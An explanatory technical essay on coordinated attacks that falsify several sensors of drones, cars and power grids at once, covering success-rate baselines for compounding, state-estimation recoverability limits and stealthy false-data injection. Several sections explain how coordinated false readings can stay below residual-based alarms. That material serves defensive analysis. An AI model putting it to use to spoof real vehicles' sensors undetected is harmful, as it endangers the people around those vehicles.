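# Attacks on several sensors at once: why their effects compound and why single-sensor robustness may not carry over

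## Sensors, learned controllers and what it means for attacks to compound

A drone, a robot arm or a self-driving car learns about its surroundings through sensors, and anyone who can falsify the readings can misdirect the machine without touching its software. Engineers have mostly studied single-sensor attacks, in which they corrupt one sensor's readings, such as satellite position, keep the others accurate, and train or test the machine under those conditions. A multi-sensor attack corrupts two or more sensors in the same period. A machine may withstand each corruption alone and still fail when they occur together. This is a particular concern for learned controllers, or policies, which are trained functions, usually neural networks, that turn sensor readings into actions.

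In *ARMOR*, Dash, Chan and colleagues (2025) trained a drone controller to fly despite false sensor readings. It coped fairly well with attacks on single sensors that its training had not included, but they describe its generalization to attacks on several sensors as "limited due to the compounding effects of the perturbations" and leave the problem to future work. A perturbation is any change to a reading or to the conditions it measures. A later paper from the same laboratory, *ASGARD* (Salehi and Pattabiraman, 2026), does not take up the problem. It defends a drone against tampering with commands after the controller has issued them, and it treats sensor attacks as out of scope on the grounds that earlier work, including *ARMOR*, already addresses them.

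The ARMOR sentence presents compounding as a cause, but the word may only describe the result. Two attacks usually do more harm than one, even if they are unrelated. The more interesting question is whether the joint loss exceeds what two unrelated attacks would cause. If it does, the combination has an effect that could not be predicted from single-sensor tests.

### The feedback loop

Salehi and Pattabiraman describe the cycle that a drone repeats throughout a flight. An onboard estimator combines the sensor measurements into one estimate of the drone's physical state $s_t$, chiefly position and velocity, a step called sensor fusion. The policy $\pi$ takes this estimate and the next point on the route, $g_t$, and produces an action $a_t = \pi(s_t, g_t)$, in their case four numbers that set pitch, roll, thrust and overall speed. The motors carry out the action, the drone moves, and the sensors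 take new measurements. A mission is safe if the drone's position $p_t$ stays within a fixed distance of the route at every step. Some learned controllers have no separate estimator and go straight from camera images to movements, in which case the fusion happens inside the network.

Because the control loop is closed, an error in one sensor can affect another. *SoK* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2022), a review of 71 papers on false sensor data in robotic vehicles, describes an example. False inertial readings make a vehicle compensate for motion that never happened, which blurs the camera image and causes the vehicle to misidentify an object, even though the attacker never tampered with the camera. The review covers conventional vehicles with separate perception and planning stages, but a learned policy runs in the same kind of loop, so an attack on one sensor can also corrupt the information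 from another.

Common drone sensors measure different things. The table lists them with the false bias that Dash and colleagues added to each in the ARMOR simulations.

| Sensor | What it measures | False bias in the ARMOR simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite positioning (GPS) | position | drift of 1–20 m, for up to 60 s |
| Gyroscope | rate of rotation, from which the estimator works out tilt | oscillation of 1–90°, for up to 60 s |
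| Accelerometer | acceleration, from which the estimator works out velocity | oscillation of 0.5–1 m/s², for up to 30 s |
| Magnetometer | compass heading | random error of 10–90°, for up to 60 s |
| Optical flow sensor | horizontal motion over the ground | random error of 0.1–0.5 m/s, for up to 30 s |
| Barometer | altitude, from air pressure | none |

Cars add cameras, LiDAR (distances from reflected laser light) and radar (distances and speeds from reflected radio waves).

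These measurements overlap, and the overlap is why engineers expect several sensors to be safer than one. Satellite positioning and the barometer both give altitude. Accelerations summed over time give a velocity, and so do successive satellite positions. The estimator, commonly an extended Kalman filter, uses a model of the vehicle's motion to predict what each sensor should report next. The difference between the report and the prediction is the residual, and a large residual marks a sensor as suspect. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Embodied AI*, a survey of more than 500 papers, describe defences for fused perception as relying on this redundancy and on checks that the different kinds of measurement agree. They also warn that attacks across several kinds of measurement can bypass defences built for each kind separately. It is easy to see how. One false sensor contradicts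 the rest, whereas two false sensors may corroborate each other and leave an honest third looking like the liar. (How many false sensors a system can tolerate in principle has a mathematical answer, which the proofs from state estimation supply.)

Redundancy also helps only if the system can tell which sensors to trust. *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks* (Dash, Karimibiuki and colleagues, 2022) points out that some recovery methods steer by a predictive model of the vehicle. The model's error stays small enough when one sensor is falsified, but it grows when several are, and the methods stop working. Other methods discard every sensor as soon as an alarm sounds. The researchers tested one of these on a drone after falsifying two of its five sensors, the satellite positioning and the accelerometer. The method also ignored the three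 sensors that had not been falsified. The drone climbed to 18 m instead of its target altitude of 10 m, and during a second attack it landed 15 m from its destination.

### Faults, disturbances and attacks

A security analysis of a widely used drone autopilot, *Reverse Engineering and Control-Aware Security Analysis of the ArduPilot UAV Framework* (2025), writes a falsified satellite reading as

$$z(t) = h(x(t)) + a(t) + v(t)$$

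where $x$ is the true state, $h$ converts it into what an honest sensor would read, $v$ is sensor noise and $a$ is whatever the attacker adds. The formula keeps apart things that are easy to run together. A gust of wind changes $x$, and honest sensors report the change correctly. A fault, such as a gyroscope that sticks or drifts, adds an error of its own, but nobody chose it. An attacker chooses $a$, and can choose it for two sensors so that their errors agree, which independent faults will seldom do by accident.

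The distinction matters for interpreting the evidence because many experiments on combined perturbations, especially those with robot arms, change the lighting or camera angle and involve no attacker. A controller that fails under two accidental changes is very unlikely to be safe against two chosen by an attacker, but surviving accidental changes is much weaker evidence that it would withstand an attack.

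An attack's possible effects depend on the threat model, the set of assumptions about the attacker. For attacks on several sensors, the threat model has four parts. One is which sensors the attacker can reach. The ARMOR work assumes five types of sensor, while Dash and colleagues' recovery paper allows any combination, including all of them. Another is how far and for how long the attacker can shift each reading, as in the table above.

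Multi-sensor attacks also differ in how well the false readings are coordinated and how much the attacker knows. Two unrelated biases that occur in the same minute already make a multi-sensor attack, but coordinated biases support each other, as when a false position drifts east while a false acceleration shows a push to the east. An attacker who knows how the alarm works can keep every residual below its threshold, for instance with a bias that grows slowly at a steady rate. One with full access to the policy's network can also compute which false readings would degrade the policy's performance most. An experiment with two preset patterns of bias, like those in the ARMOR tests, therefore leaves the coordinated and well-informed attacker largely unexamined.

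### Three senses of "compound"

A hypothetical drone completes 100% of its missions when its sensors are not under attack, 80% under attack A and 70% under attack B. What completion rate under both attacks at once would show that they compound?

In the weakest sense of compounding, any result below 70% would count, since the joint loss is then larger than either single loss. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a benchmark for robot-arm controllers, uses a measure of this kind called the "weakest-single gap", which is success under the combination minus the lowest success under any of its members. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* states that a negative gap does not by itself establish an interaction, because failures that accumulate independently would produce one too.

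A more demanding sense of compounding compares the result with the multiplicative baseline. If attack A alone leaves 80% of missions intact and attack B alone leaves 70%, this baseline predicts that the two together leave 0.8 × 0.7 = 56%. The most demanding sense uses the additive baseline, which adds the losses of 20 and 30 points and predicts that 50% of missions survive. The interaction is the part of the joint effect that the chosen baseline does not predict.

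In general, if $S_0$ is the success rate with no attack and $S_A$ and $S_B$ are the rates under each attack alone, the predictions are

$$\text{additive: } S_A + S_B - S_0 \qquad \text{multiplicative: } \frac{S_A S_B}{S_0}$$

The additive baseline predicts a larger loss than the multiplicative one. The difference is $(S_0 - S_A)(S_0 - S_B)/S_0$, which is 6 points in the example and is never negative when both attacks do harm. The three senses are therefore nested, because a loss that exceeds the additive baseline also exceeds the multiplicative one, though the reverse is not always true.

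| Measured success under both attacks | Worse than either attack alone (below 70%) | Worse than multiplicative (below 56%) | Worse than additive (below 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | yes | no | no |
| 53% | yes | yes | no |
| 45% | yes | yes | yes |

The 53% in the middle row is ambiguous, because one researcher could conclude that the attacks amplify each other and another could conclude from the same flight logs that they partly cancel.

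Ecologists have faced the same problem of definition when studying how heat, pollution and other stressors combine. *Reconceptualizing synergism and antagonism among multiple stressors* contrasts two reviews. One used a loose definition of synergy and found it in over half of 150 studies; the other applied the additive baseline to 112 experiments and found it in a third. The reviews covered different experiments, so the definition may not explain the whole gap, but it probably explains much of it.

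When each drone mission simply succeeds or fails, the multiplicative baseline is the natural reading of "two unrelated attacks". Suppose that out of 100 missions, attack A alone would defeat 20 and attack B alone would defeat 30. If the 20 are all among the 30, 70 missions would survive either attack alone. If the two groups overlap only as much as chance would produce, 6 missions fall to both attacks and 56 survive. If they don't overlap, 50 survive. The multiplicative baseline gives 56, because it assumes that the missions each attack defeats are unrelated. *Environmental stressors, complex interactions and marine benthic communities' responses* makes a similar choice, using a multiplicative baseline for mortality and an additive one for measures such as energy content.

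The additive baseline is still useful because it is the lowest joint success rate that the single-attack failures could explain. If joint success is below 50%, some missions must have failed that would have survived either attack alone, assuming that a mission flown twice under the same attack ends the same way. Between 50% and 56%, that conclusion does not follow, because A and B may simply cause different missions to fail.

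The additive model can give impossible predictions when the single attacks are severe. If A leaves 40% of missions successful and B leaves 30%, it predicts a success rate of −30%. Every drone will do better than that, because a success rate cannot fall below zero. *Hypothesis‐Driven Research on Multiple Stressors* makes the same point about populations and biomass, and concludes that a departure from this kind of additive prediction does not imply an interaction.

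### The four-condition test

Both formulas need the same inputs, so a full test runs one controller on the same missions under four conditions: no attack, A alone, B alone, and both. Leaving one out can reverse the conclusion. Suppose a drone succeeds in 72% of missions under A, 63% under B and 48% under both, but nobody measured its success without an attack. If its clean success is 90%, the multiplicative baseline predicts 50.4%, so the lower observed rate of 48% counts as an interaction. If its clean success is 100%, the baseline predicts 45.4%, and the combined attack does no more damage than expected.

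The paired tests in the ARMOR paper cover only two of the four conditions. They compare, for example, an attack on the gyroscope with an attack on the gyroscope and accelerometer together, but they don't include the same policy's success rate under an accelerometer attack alone or under no attack. They therefore can't establish compounding even in the weakest sense, because the accelerometer attack alone might have done as much damage as the combined attack.

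The number of trials also matters, a problem that *Are experiment sample sizes adequate to detect biologically important interactions* raises in ecology. With 100 missions, a measured rate of 53% has a 95% margin of about 10 points either way, a range that includes both baselines. Narrowing the margin to 3 points takes roughly a thousand missions. The baselines also come from measured rates, so they add their own error.

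Even four well-measured averages can hide changes in individual missions. In *Beyond Single-Axis Testing*, Sawada and Kasahara (2026) run robot-arm policies from the same starting state under each perturbation alone and then under all of them at once, with the perturbation values unchanged. This lets them count emergent failures, where the robot succeeds under every single perturbation but fails under the combination, and compensated successes, where it fails under at least one perturbation alone but succeeds under the combination. The two shift the average in opposite directions and can cancel out. In the drone example, suppose that 56 of 100 missions survive both attacks when each is applied alone, that 10 of these fail when the attacks are combined, and that 10 of the other 44 succeed. The joint rate is still 56%, exactly matching the multiplicative baseline, although 20 of the 100 missions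 are emergent failures or compensated successes.

Sawada and Kasahara's independence prediction needs care when compared with the multiplicative baseline, because it multiplies the raw success rates without dividing by clean success. For a policy that fails 4% of undisturbed trials, six harmless perturbations would give a predicted success rate of about 78% rather than 96%. They also caution that when a single perturbation already brings a policy's success close to zero, the lack of any further drop under the combination is weak evidence that the perturbations do not interact, because the policy has almost no success left to lose.

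## Proofs from state estimation: how many false sensors a system can tolerate

For a simple enough system, one can calculate the combined effect of two false sensors without flying the missions that the four-condition test requires. The smallest useful case has three sensors that all measure the same quantity.

### Three sensors, one quantity

Suppose the true value is 10, every honest sensor reads exactly 10, and an attacker adds 5 to each sensor within reach. The least-squares estimator picks the value that minimizes the sum of squared residuals, which for three equally reliable sensors is the average of their readings. An alarm sounds when the sum of squared residuals is too large.

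| Readings | False sensors | Estimate | Sum of squared residuals | Sensor with the largest residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 15 | one | 11.67 | 16.67 | the false one |
| 10, 15, 15 | two | 13.33 | 16.67 | the honest one |
| 15, 15, 15 | three | 15 | 0 | none |

Two false sensors trigger exactly as strong an alarm as one, but the largest residual now belongs to the correct sensor. With one false sensor, the residuals are −1.67, −1.67 and 3.33, and an engineer who discards the sensor with the largest residual recovers the true value of 10. With two, the residuals are −3.33, 1.67 and 1.67, so the same procedure discards the only correct sensor and gives an estimate of 15. The alarm then stops because the remaining two sensors agree perfectly. If all three sensors are false, no alarm is triggered at any point.

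The two attacks don't compound when the system averages its sensors. One false sensor shifts the estimate by 1.67 and two shift it by 3.33, as the additive baseline predicts. Under the discarding rule, the error is 0 when only the second or only the third sensor is false, but 5 when both are. The additive baseline predicts an error of 0 for both, so the entire error comes from the interaction. The discarding step that makes the system immune to any single false sensor also lets two false sensors that agree determine the estimate. A learned detector that looks for one inconsistent input has the same problem.

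Whether the false sensors agree matters as much as how many there are. If the two false sensors read 15 and 5, the average and the middle reading are both still 10, but the sum of squared residuals rises to 50. These opposite biases cancel, so together they do less harm than either would alone, and the larger residuals make them easier to detect.

With more sensors of the same kind, voting works as long as fewer than half are false. Three sensors tolerate one false reading, four also tolerate only one because two could tie the vote, and five tolerate two. Any disagreement shows that something is wrong, even when it is unclear which sensors are false, so an attacker has to falsify every sensor to avoid suspicion.

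### False data in power grids

The sensors on a vehicle mostly measure different things, so one can't simply count votes. The general problem uses a linear version of the earlier formula for a falsified satellite reading,

$$z = Hx + a + e$$

with $n$ state variables in $x$, $m$ readings in $z$, the attacker's addition $a$ and noise $e$. The matrix $H$ records how each reading depends on each part of the state. In the three-sensor example $H$ is a column of three ones.

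Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, studied this equation because grid operators use it to work out the state of a network from its meters. They showed that the alarm has a blind spot. If the attacker chooses $a = Hc$ for some vector $c$, the false readings are exactly the ones honest meters would give if the true state were $x + c$. The least-squares estimate $\hat{x}$ moves to $\hat{x} + c$, and the residual becomes

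$$(z + Hc) - H(\hat{x} + c) = z - H\hat{x}$$

which is what it was before the attack. The size of $c$ drops out, so an error of any magnitude passes, and a stricter alarm threshold won't catch it without also rejecting the honest readings.

Any other attack is the sum of two parts. One has the form $Hc$ and shifts the estimate without affecting the alarm. The other is perpendicular to every column of $H$ and can trigger the alarm, but doesn't change the estimate. For example, adding 5 to only the third of the three sensors gives the parts (1.67, 1.67, 1.67) and (−1.67, −1.67, 3.33). When the attacker adds 5 to all three, the first parts sum to (5, 5, 5) and the second parts cancel. In a linear estimator the shifts only add up, but the residuals that would have revealed them can cancel, which is why false sensors that agree with one another can go undetected.

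The attacker must falsify one reading for each non-zero entry in $Hc$, so a well-informed attacker looks for a $c$ that produces few of them. Liu and colleagues simulated attacks on five standard test grids, the smallest with 27 meters and the largest with 1,122. The table gives their counts for the largest grid, except in the last row, which uses their general formula, $m - n + 1$, with $m = 1{,}122$ meters and $n = 299$ state variables.

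| What the attacker wants | Meters to falsify, out of 1,122 |
|---|---|
| an undetected error somewhere in the state | 4 |
| a chosen error in one chosen variable, with no effect on the others | at most 10 for most variables, under 40 for any |
| chosen errors in ten variables | 55 to 140 |
| certainty that some undetected error is possible, whichever meters are within reach | 824 |

The first figure was 4 in all five grids, even the 27-meter grid. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the structure of $H$. Distant parts of a grid are not connected, so each state variable influences only a few meters. In the largest grid, the least-observed variable influences four, and the other 1,118 meters don't help protect it. An attacker who can't choose which meters to control needs far more of them. When the attacker controlled a random 30% of the meters, the chance that some undetected attack existed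 was about 60% in the largest grid and about 10% in the 490-meter grid.

Power engineers had known since the 1980s that correlated errors could give a good meter the largest residual, and they had built methods to identify such "interacting" errors. But those methods all begin with the same threshold test, which an attack of the form $Hc$ passes, so the later steps never run. The simulations favor the attacker by assuming that the attacker knows $H$, which grid companies usually keep secret, and that the grid follows a linearized model, which ignores part of the real physics.

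### Removing any 2s sensors

The power-grid analysis takes one set of readings at a time. A vehicle's estimator can also use the way readings change, which gives it another check on the attacker. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, worked out how much this helps in a linear system,

$$x(t+1) = Ax(t), \qquad y(t) = Cx(t) + e(t)$$

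where $A$ describes how the state changes from one step to the next, $C$ plays the role that $H$ played above, and $e(t)$ now stands for the attack. (The controller's own commands can be left out, because the estimator knows them and can subtract them.) The attacker controls at most $s$ sensors, the same ones throughout, and can make them read anything at all. The estimator knows $A$ and $C$ but doesn't know which sensors are false. There is no noise.

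The number of false sensors a system can tolerate depends on observability. A system is observable from a given set of sensors if no two different starting states produce the same sequence of readings. Satellite positioning by itself makes both the position and the velocity of a drone observable, since successive positions reveal the velocity. An optical flow sensor measures only motion, so it cannot make position observable, and a drone hovering at one end of a field gives the same readings as one hovering at the other.

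Shoukry and Tabuada (2013) state in *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks* that an estimator can recover the true state despite $s$ false sensors if and only if the system stays observable no matter which $2s$ sensors are removed. Equivalently, Fawzi and colleagues require every non-zero difference $z$ between two starting states to affect the readings of more than $2s$ sensors.

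The number is $2s$ rather than $s$ because the false sensors could be in either of two groups of $s$. Suppose some difference $z$ shows up in only $2s$ sensors, and split them into two groups of $s$, L and R. If the vehicle started at $z$, the attacker can make the sensors in R read as if it had started at 0. If it started at 0, the attacker can make the sensors in L read as if it had started at $z$. In both cases, the readings from L match a start at $z$, those from R match a start at 0, and the remaining sensors read the same for either state. The readings are therefore identical, and each case needs only $s$ false sensors, so no algorithm can tell which one occurred.

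The converse also holds. If two different starting states can both explain the readings with $s$ false sensors each, their difference can only show up in sensors that are false under one explanation or the other, and there are at most $2s$ of those. So if every difference between starting states shows up in more than $2s$ sensors, the estimator is never left with two candidates.

For example, a drone that moves along a line might have two position sensors and one velocity sensor. One position sensor reads 0 m, the other reads 5 m, and the velocity sensor reads zero. The drone may be at 0 m with a false second sensor or at 5 m with a false first sensor, and the velocity reading fits both. These three sensors therefore cannot tolerate a single false one, although three position sensors could. The estimator can still detect that a sensor is false, because the two position readings disagree.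 Detection without correction is a weaker guarantee, and by the same reasoning it requires the system to stay observable after the removal of any $s$ sensors.

Since removing every sensor leaves nothing to observe, the theorem implies that no system can recover its state once half its sensors are false. Fawzi and colleagues prove that almost every choice of $A$ and $C$ reaches this limit, so a system with $p$ sensors tolerates any number of false ones below $p/2$. But "almost every" refers to matrices with arbitrary entries, and engineers don't build systems that way. Fawzi and colleagues give the example of a power network with 35 sensors, for which the general limit is 17. Only one of the 35 measures a rotor angle directly, and if that sensor is false, the state can't be recovered. They therefore had to exempt it from attack in their simulations, where their algorithm recovered the state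 in every run with up to 4 randomly chosen false sensors and in over 90% of runs with up to 12.

Drones are more like this network than like a random matrix. Of the sensors in the ARMOR simulations, only satellite positioning measures the drone's horizontal position. If it and any other sensor are removed, horizontal position is no longer observable, so the theorem gives no guarantee against even one false sensor. The theorem assumes no knowledge of the starting state, however. A real drone is somewhat better off because its takeoff position is known and it can track its own motion from there for a while.

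Recovering the state may be possible in principle but too slow to be useful. The best possible algorithm searches for the smallest set of false sensors that would explain the readings. This search is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in every case. Fawzi and colleagues use a faster approximation instead. On a randomly generated system with 20 sensors, where the theoretical limit is 9 false sensors, the approximation recovered the state every time with up to 5.

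Later work relaxes some of the assumptions. *A Satisfiability Modulo Theory Approach to Secure State Reconstruction* (2015) covers certain nonlinear systems by extending the idea of removing sensors and checking what remains observable. Noise is harder to accommodate. *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) shows that the $2s$ condition guarantees recovery with zero error only when there is no noise.

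### Errors that grow while the alarm stays silent

*The Vulnerability of Cyber-Physical System under Stealthy Attacks* (2020) describes noise as a shelter for the attacker, because an alarm has to tolerate ordinary noise and so can miss a small false bias. One such bias does little harm, but many of them can add up over time.

Mo and Sinopoli (2010), in *False data injection attacks in control systems*, asked when this can happen to a system with a Kalman filter, a standard controller and a failure detector. They gave a necessary and sufficient condition for an attacker to destabilize the system without setting off the detector. (The web page for the paper warns that its proof of one theorem is wrong, although the theorem itself is correct.)

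The mechanism is visible in the filter's own equations. Let $\Delta e$ be the change that the attack causes in the estimation error, $\Delta r$ the change that it causes in the residual, and $L$ the filter's gain, which sets how strongly the filter reacts to a residual. Then

$$\Delta e(t+1) = A\,\Delta e(t) - L\,\Delta r(t+1)$$

The attacker has to keep $\Delta r$ small to stay hidden, and *Coding Schemes for Securing Cyber-Physical Systems Against Stealthy Data Injection Attacks* (2016) also includes this requirement in its definition of a stealthy attack. But nothing in the equation keeps $\Delta e$ small. Each step adds a little to the error, and $A$ carries the accumulated error into the next step.

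How the error changes over time depends on the eigenvalues of $A$. An eigenvector is a combination of state variables that $A$ multiplies by a fixed number at each step, and that number is its eigenvalue $\lambda$. Suppose the attacker can add 0.1 to the error at every step. If $\lambda = 0.9$, old errors fade, and the total never exceeds 1. If $\lambda = 1$, old errors persist, and the total reaches 5 after 50 steps; if $\lambda = 1.1$, they grow, and it reaches about 116.

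The attacker also has to hide the error that has already built up, and this determines which sensors must be false. *Relaxing Integrity Requirements for Attack-Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) states the exact condition. The error can grow without bound, undetected, if and only if $A$ has an eigenvector $v$ with $|\lambda| \geq 1$ such that

- the attacker controls every sensor whose reading changes when the state moves along $v$, and
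- the attacker can steer the error onto $v$ in steps that stay below the alarm.

Sensors that don't respond to $v$ can all be uncompromised, as with the drone that has two position sensors and a velocity sensor. A shift in position persists unchanged from one step to the next, so its eigenvalue is exactly 1, which is just large enough. An attacker who controls both position sensors can make their readings drift together, slowly enough that the mismatch with the uncompromised velocity sensor looks like noise.

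This example proves that the effects of attacks on several sensors compound in one class of systems. If a stealthy attacker controls either one of the two position sensors, they can cause only a limited error, because comparison with the other sensor exposes any shift that grows large. An attacker who controls both can cause an unlimited error without being detected. The sum of the two single-sensor errors is limited, so given enough time the joint error must exceed this additive baseline, whatever the units or the threshold. The proof assumes that the system responds when the alarm sounds. Without a response, the single-sensor error is also unlimited, because an attacker who doesn't mind detection can shift one sensor's readings as far as they like.

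A drone whose only source of horizontal position is satellite positioning doesn't have this protection. Only one sensor responds to $v$, so attacking that sensor is enough. Whether two attacks compound in this way therefore depends on how many sensors measure the vulnerable quantity. An attacker gains nothing by combining attacks on two sensors that measure unrelated things.

Other versions of the problem show a similar all-or-nothing pattern. *Secure Distributed Consensus Estimation under False Data Injection Attacks* (2025) considers a network of sensors that exchange estimates, with an attacker who falsifies the messages between them. A perfectly stealthy attack can cause only a bounded error if any part of the paper's condition fails, so the paper recommends arranging the sensors to make it fail. *Attack-Resilient State Estimation with Intermittent Data Authentication* (2020) assumes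 that noise never exceeds a fixed limit. When the attacker controls every sensor, the error can become arbitrarily large in a single step. The paper also shows that the error can grow without bound even in a stable system if the estimator searches for the smallest set of false sensors. The requirement that $|\lambda| \geq 1$ therefore depends on the choice of estimator.

Error that grows "without bound" also needs unlimited time to do so, and a drone's flight may last ten minutes. *Integrity Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* offers a more practical measure by characterizing all the states and estimation errors that an undetected attacker can reach, which a designer can compare with a safety margin. *Relaxing Integrity Requirements* finds that occasionally guaranteeing the integrity of sensor readings greatly restricts stealthy attacks, even on systems that would otherwise allow unlimited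 error.

### Controllers that use camera images

A Kalman filter needs a formula for what each sensor should read, and no simple formula predicts a camera image. Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic (2022), in *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems*, analyse controllers that turn camera images and physical measurements, such as inertial readings, directly into commands. They find conditions under which an attacker can force a vehicle, even one with nonlinear dynamics, into an unsafe region without triggering any kind of detector, statistical or learned.

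A linear sketch explains how this is possible. Suppose the vehicle is really in state $x$, and the attacker falsifies the readings so that it appears to be in state $x - s$. The controller $\pi$ acts on the apparent state, which gives

$$x(t+1) = Ax(t) + B\,\pi\big(x(t) - s(t)\big)$$

where $B$ describes the effect of the commands. Now let the attacker update the shift by $s(t+1) = As(t)$. Subtract this from the equation above, and the apparent state $x - s$ turns out to follow exactly the path of an ordinary flight without an attack, from a slightly different starting point. The detector has only a normal flight to examine. Meanwhile $s$ grows if the vehicle is unstable without control, and the real state moves away with it.

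This also explains why, as Khazraei and colleagues show, a vehicle is more vulnerable when it diverges faster without control, and also when its controller brings it back to equilibrium faster. Faster divergence makes $s$ grow more quickly. A faster controller more quickly erases the small difference in starting point, which is the attack's only trace in the readings, so improving control in this way also makes the attack harder to detect.

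The attack requires a great deal of coordination because every reading that responds to the shift, whether from the camera or an inertial sensor, has to be consistent with the same false state. To produce such readings, the attacker must know where the vehicle really is. Khazraei and colleagues find that the probability of escaping detection can come arbitrarily close to one as the attacker's estimate of the true state improves. Without an accurate estimate, that probability depends on how well the controller performs when there is no attack. Their conditions are sufficient for the attack but may not be necessary, so a system that doesn't meet them may still be vulnerable.

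### What this means for a policy with no residual check

Many learned policies have no residual and no alarm. Bai and Gupta point out that the need to stay undetected limits the attacker, since one who doesn't care about detection can supply arbitrarily bad data. The limits on stealthy attacks therefore don't carry over to a policy that never checks for consistency. A single false sensor may have an effect on such a policy that would take several false sensors in a monitored system.

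The limits on state recovery largely apply to end-to-end policies too, even though such policies never compute the state. Fawzi and colleagues prove that if a controller drives the system back to its target fast enough despite any $s$ false sensors, then the readings must contain enough information to recover the state despite $s$ false sensors. Their theorem allows the controller to be any function of past and present readings, which includes a neural network with memory.

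The proof again uses two situations with identical readings, one where the vehicle starts at the target and one where it starts somewhere else. Identical readings produce identical commands. In the first situation the vehicle has to stay at the target, so the commands must have no effect. They then have no effect in the second situation either, so they never steer the vehicle to the target.

"Fast enough" means that the distance to the target shrinks by a factor smaller than the absolute value of every eigenvalue of $A$. For the simple model of a drone's position and velocity, where both eigenvalues are 1, any steady exponential return to the target qualifies. The theorem doesn't apply to a system that settles by itself. Fawzi and colleagues give the example of a system whose state halves at every step. A controller that ignores its sensors keeps this system stable under any number of attacks,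 although an estimator couldn't correct even one.

These results don't fully apply to real policies. They assume linear motion, readings that depend linearly on the state, and an accurate model, whereas a policy that works from camera images has none of these. They also let the attacker choose readings of any size, but the biases in the ARMOR experiments are bounded, and a bounded bias may do only bounded harm even where the $2s$ condition fails. In the three-sensor example, an attacker who can add at most 5 cannot shift the average or the middle reading by more than 5.

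The gap on the other side probably matters more in practice. The $2s$ condition describes what the best possible algorithm could achieve with the readings, but training isn't guaranteed to find that algorithm. A trained network might weigh its sensors much as the average does, and then the errors from two attacks would roughly add. Or it might have learned something like the discarding rule, which tolerates either false sensor alone but fails when the two agree. The proofs don't rule out either possibility, and because a neural network is nonlinear, it can also respond to two biases in ways that neither rule would.

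## Mathematical reasons a learned policy can withstand each attack but not both

A car has two distance sensors and brakes when the smaller of their readings is below 10 m. An obstacle stands 6 m ahead. If an attacker raises only one reading to 20 m, the other is still 6 m and the car brakes. If the attacker raises both, the car does not brake.

Testing with one false reading at a time would never reveal this failure, however high that reading is. The rule also makes the car brake needlessly on a clear road when one reading is falsely low. Braking only when both readings are below 10 m prevents those needless stops, but then one inflated reading is enough to keep the car from braking for a real obstacle. No rule for two sensors avoids both mistakes, because readings of 6 m and 20 m are possible whichever sensor is false. The drone's two position sensors in the estimation proofs have the same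 ambiguity.

*Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties* (2021) formalizes what the braking rule achieves as a property called "redundancy". The paper groups the features that an attacker can easily change, and requires that nobody can evade a confident detection without changing at least one feature in every group. The property guarantees nothing once the attacker has changed a feature in every group.

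Suppose an attacker can shift one reading by $a$ and another by $b$. The single-sensor attacks lie on the two lines where $a$ or $b$ is zero, and the joint attacks fill the rest of the rectangle those lines span. Results on the lines do not constrain the policy's behavior elsewhere in the rectangle. For example, adding the term $ab$ to a policy's output would not change the result of any single-sensor test, because $ab$ is zero whenever $a$ or $b$ is. The untested region also grows quickly with the number of sensors. Five sensors with 20 possible false values each allow 100 single-sensor attacks and about 4.1 million attacks in all.

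Common benchmarks test perturbations one at a time. *TESTNAV* (2026) points out that ImageNet-C, a standard test of image classifiers, applies its 19 types of corruption separately and so can't capture interactions between them.

### When the effects only add

Real policies are not arbitrary functions, and for the simplest kind the single-sensor results do determine the joint result. Suppose a policy acts correctly as long as a linear score stays above zero:

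$$s = \sum_i w_i^\top x_i + c$$

Here $x_i$ is the list of numbers from sensor $i$, $w_i$ is the list of their weights, and $c$ is a constant. The attacker adds $\delta_i$ to $x_i$, with a separate limit $\|\delta_i\| \le \varepsilon_i$ for each sensor. The norm $\|\cdot\|$ measures the size of the change, for instance by its largest entry in absolute value.

The damage that one unit of perturbation can do to sensor $i$'s part of the score is the dual norm of its weights, $\|w_i\|_* = \max_{\|\delta\| \le 1} w_i^\top \delta$. Sensor $i$ can therefore lower the score by at most $\varepsilon_i \|w_i\|_*$. Because the limits are separate, using up the limit on one sensor leaves the others untouched, and the attacker can reach every worst case at once:

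$$\text{largest drop in } s = \sum_i \varepsilon_i \|w_i\|_*$$

*Robust Adversarial Learning via Sparsifying Front Ends* (2018) covers the case where a single limit, $\varepsilon$, applies to the change in each entry. The dual norm is then the sum of the absolute weights, and the optimal attack shifts each entry by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign.

For example, suppose the score is 10 before any attack. Sensor A has weights 6 and −8 and a limit of 0.5 per entry, so attacking it can lower the score by 0.5 × (6 + 8) = 7 points. Sensor B has one weight of 3 and a limit of 2, so attacking it can lower the score by 6. The score falls to 3 when only A is attacked, to 4 when only B is attacked, and to −3 when both are. The policy therefore withstands either attack alone but fails under both, even though the damage to the score is exactly additive.

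This complicates the baselines for success rates. A mission's margin is the score it would have had without an attack, and the mission fails when the damage exceeds that margin. The joint failure rate therefore depends on how margins are spread across missions. The table shows the effect of the same two attacks, which do 7 and 6 points of damage, on three hypothetical sets of missions.

| Margins | Failures under A | Under B | Under both | Multiplicative baseline | Additive baseline |
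|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all equal to 10 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| spread evenly from 0 to 20 | 35% | 30% | 65% | 54.5% | 65% |
| half at 2, half at 18 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 75% | 100% |

The policy is the same in every row, and the two attacks don't interact in its score. But in success rates, they compound strongly in the first row and overlap completely in the last. (The multiplicative baseline would be exact if the margins followed an exponential distribution.) A joint loss beyond the additive baseline endangers the missions, but it doesn't show that the attacks interact in the policy's response. Testing for that interaction requires a continuous measure, such as the commands or the distance from the route.

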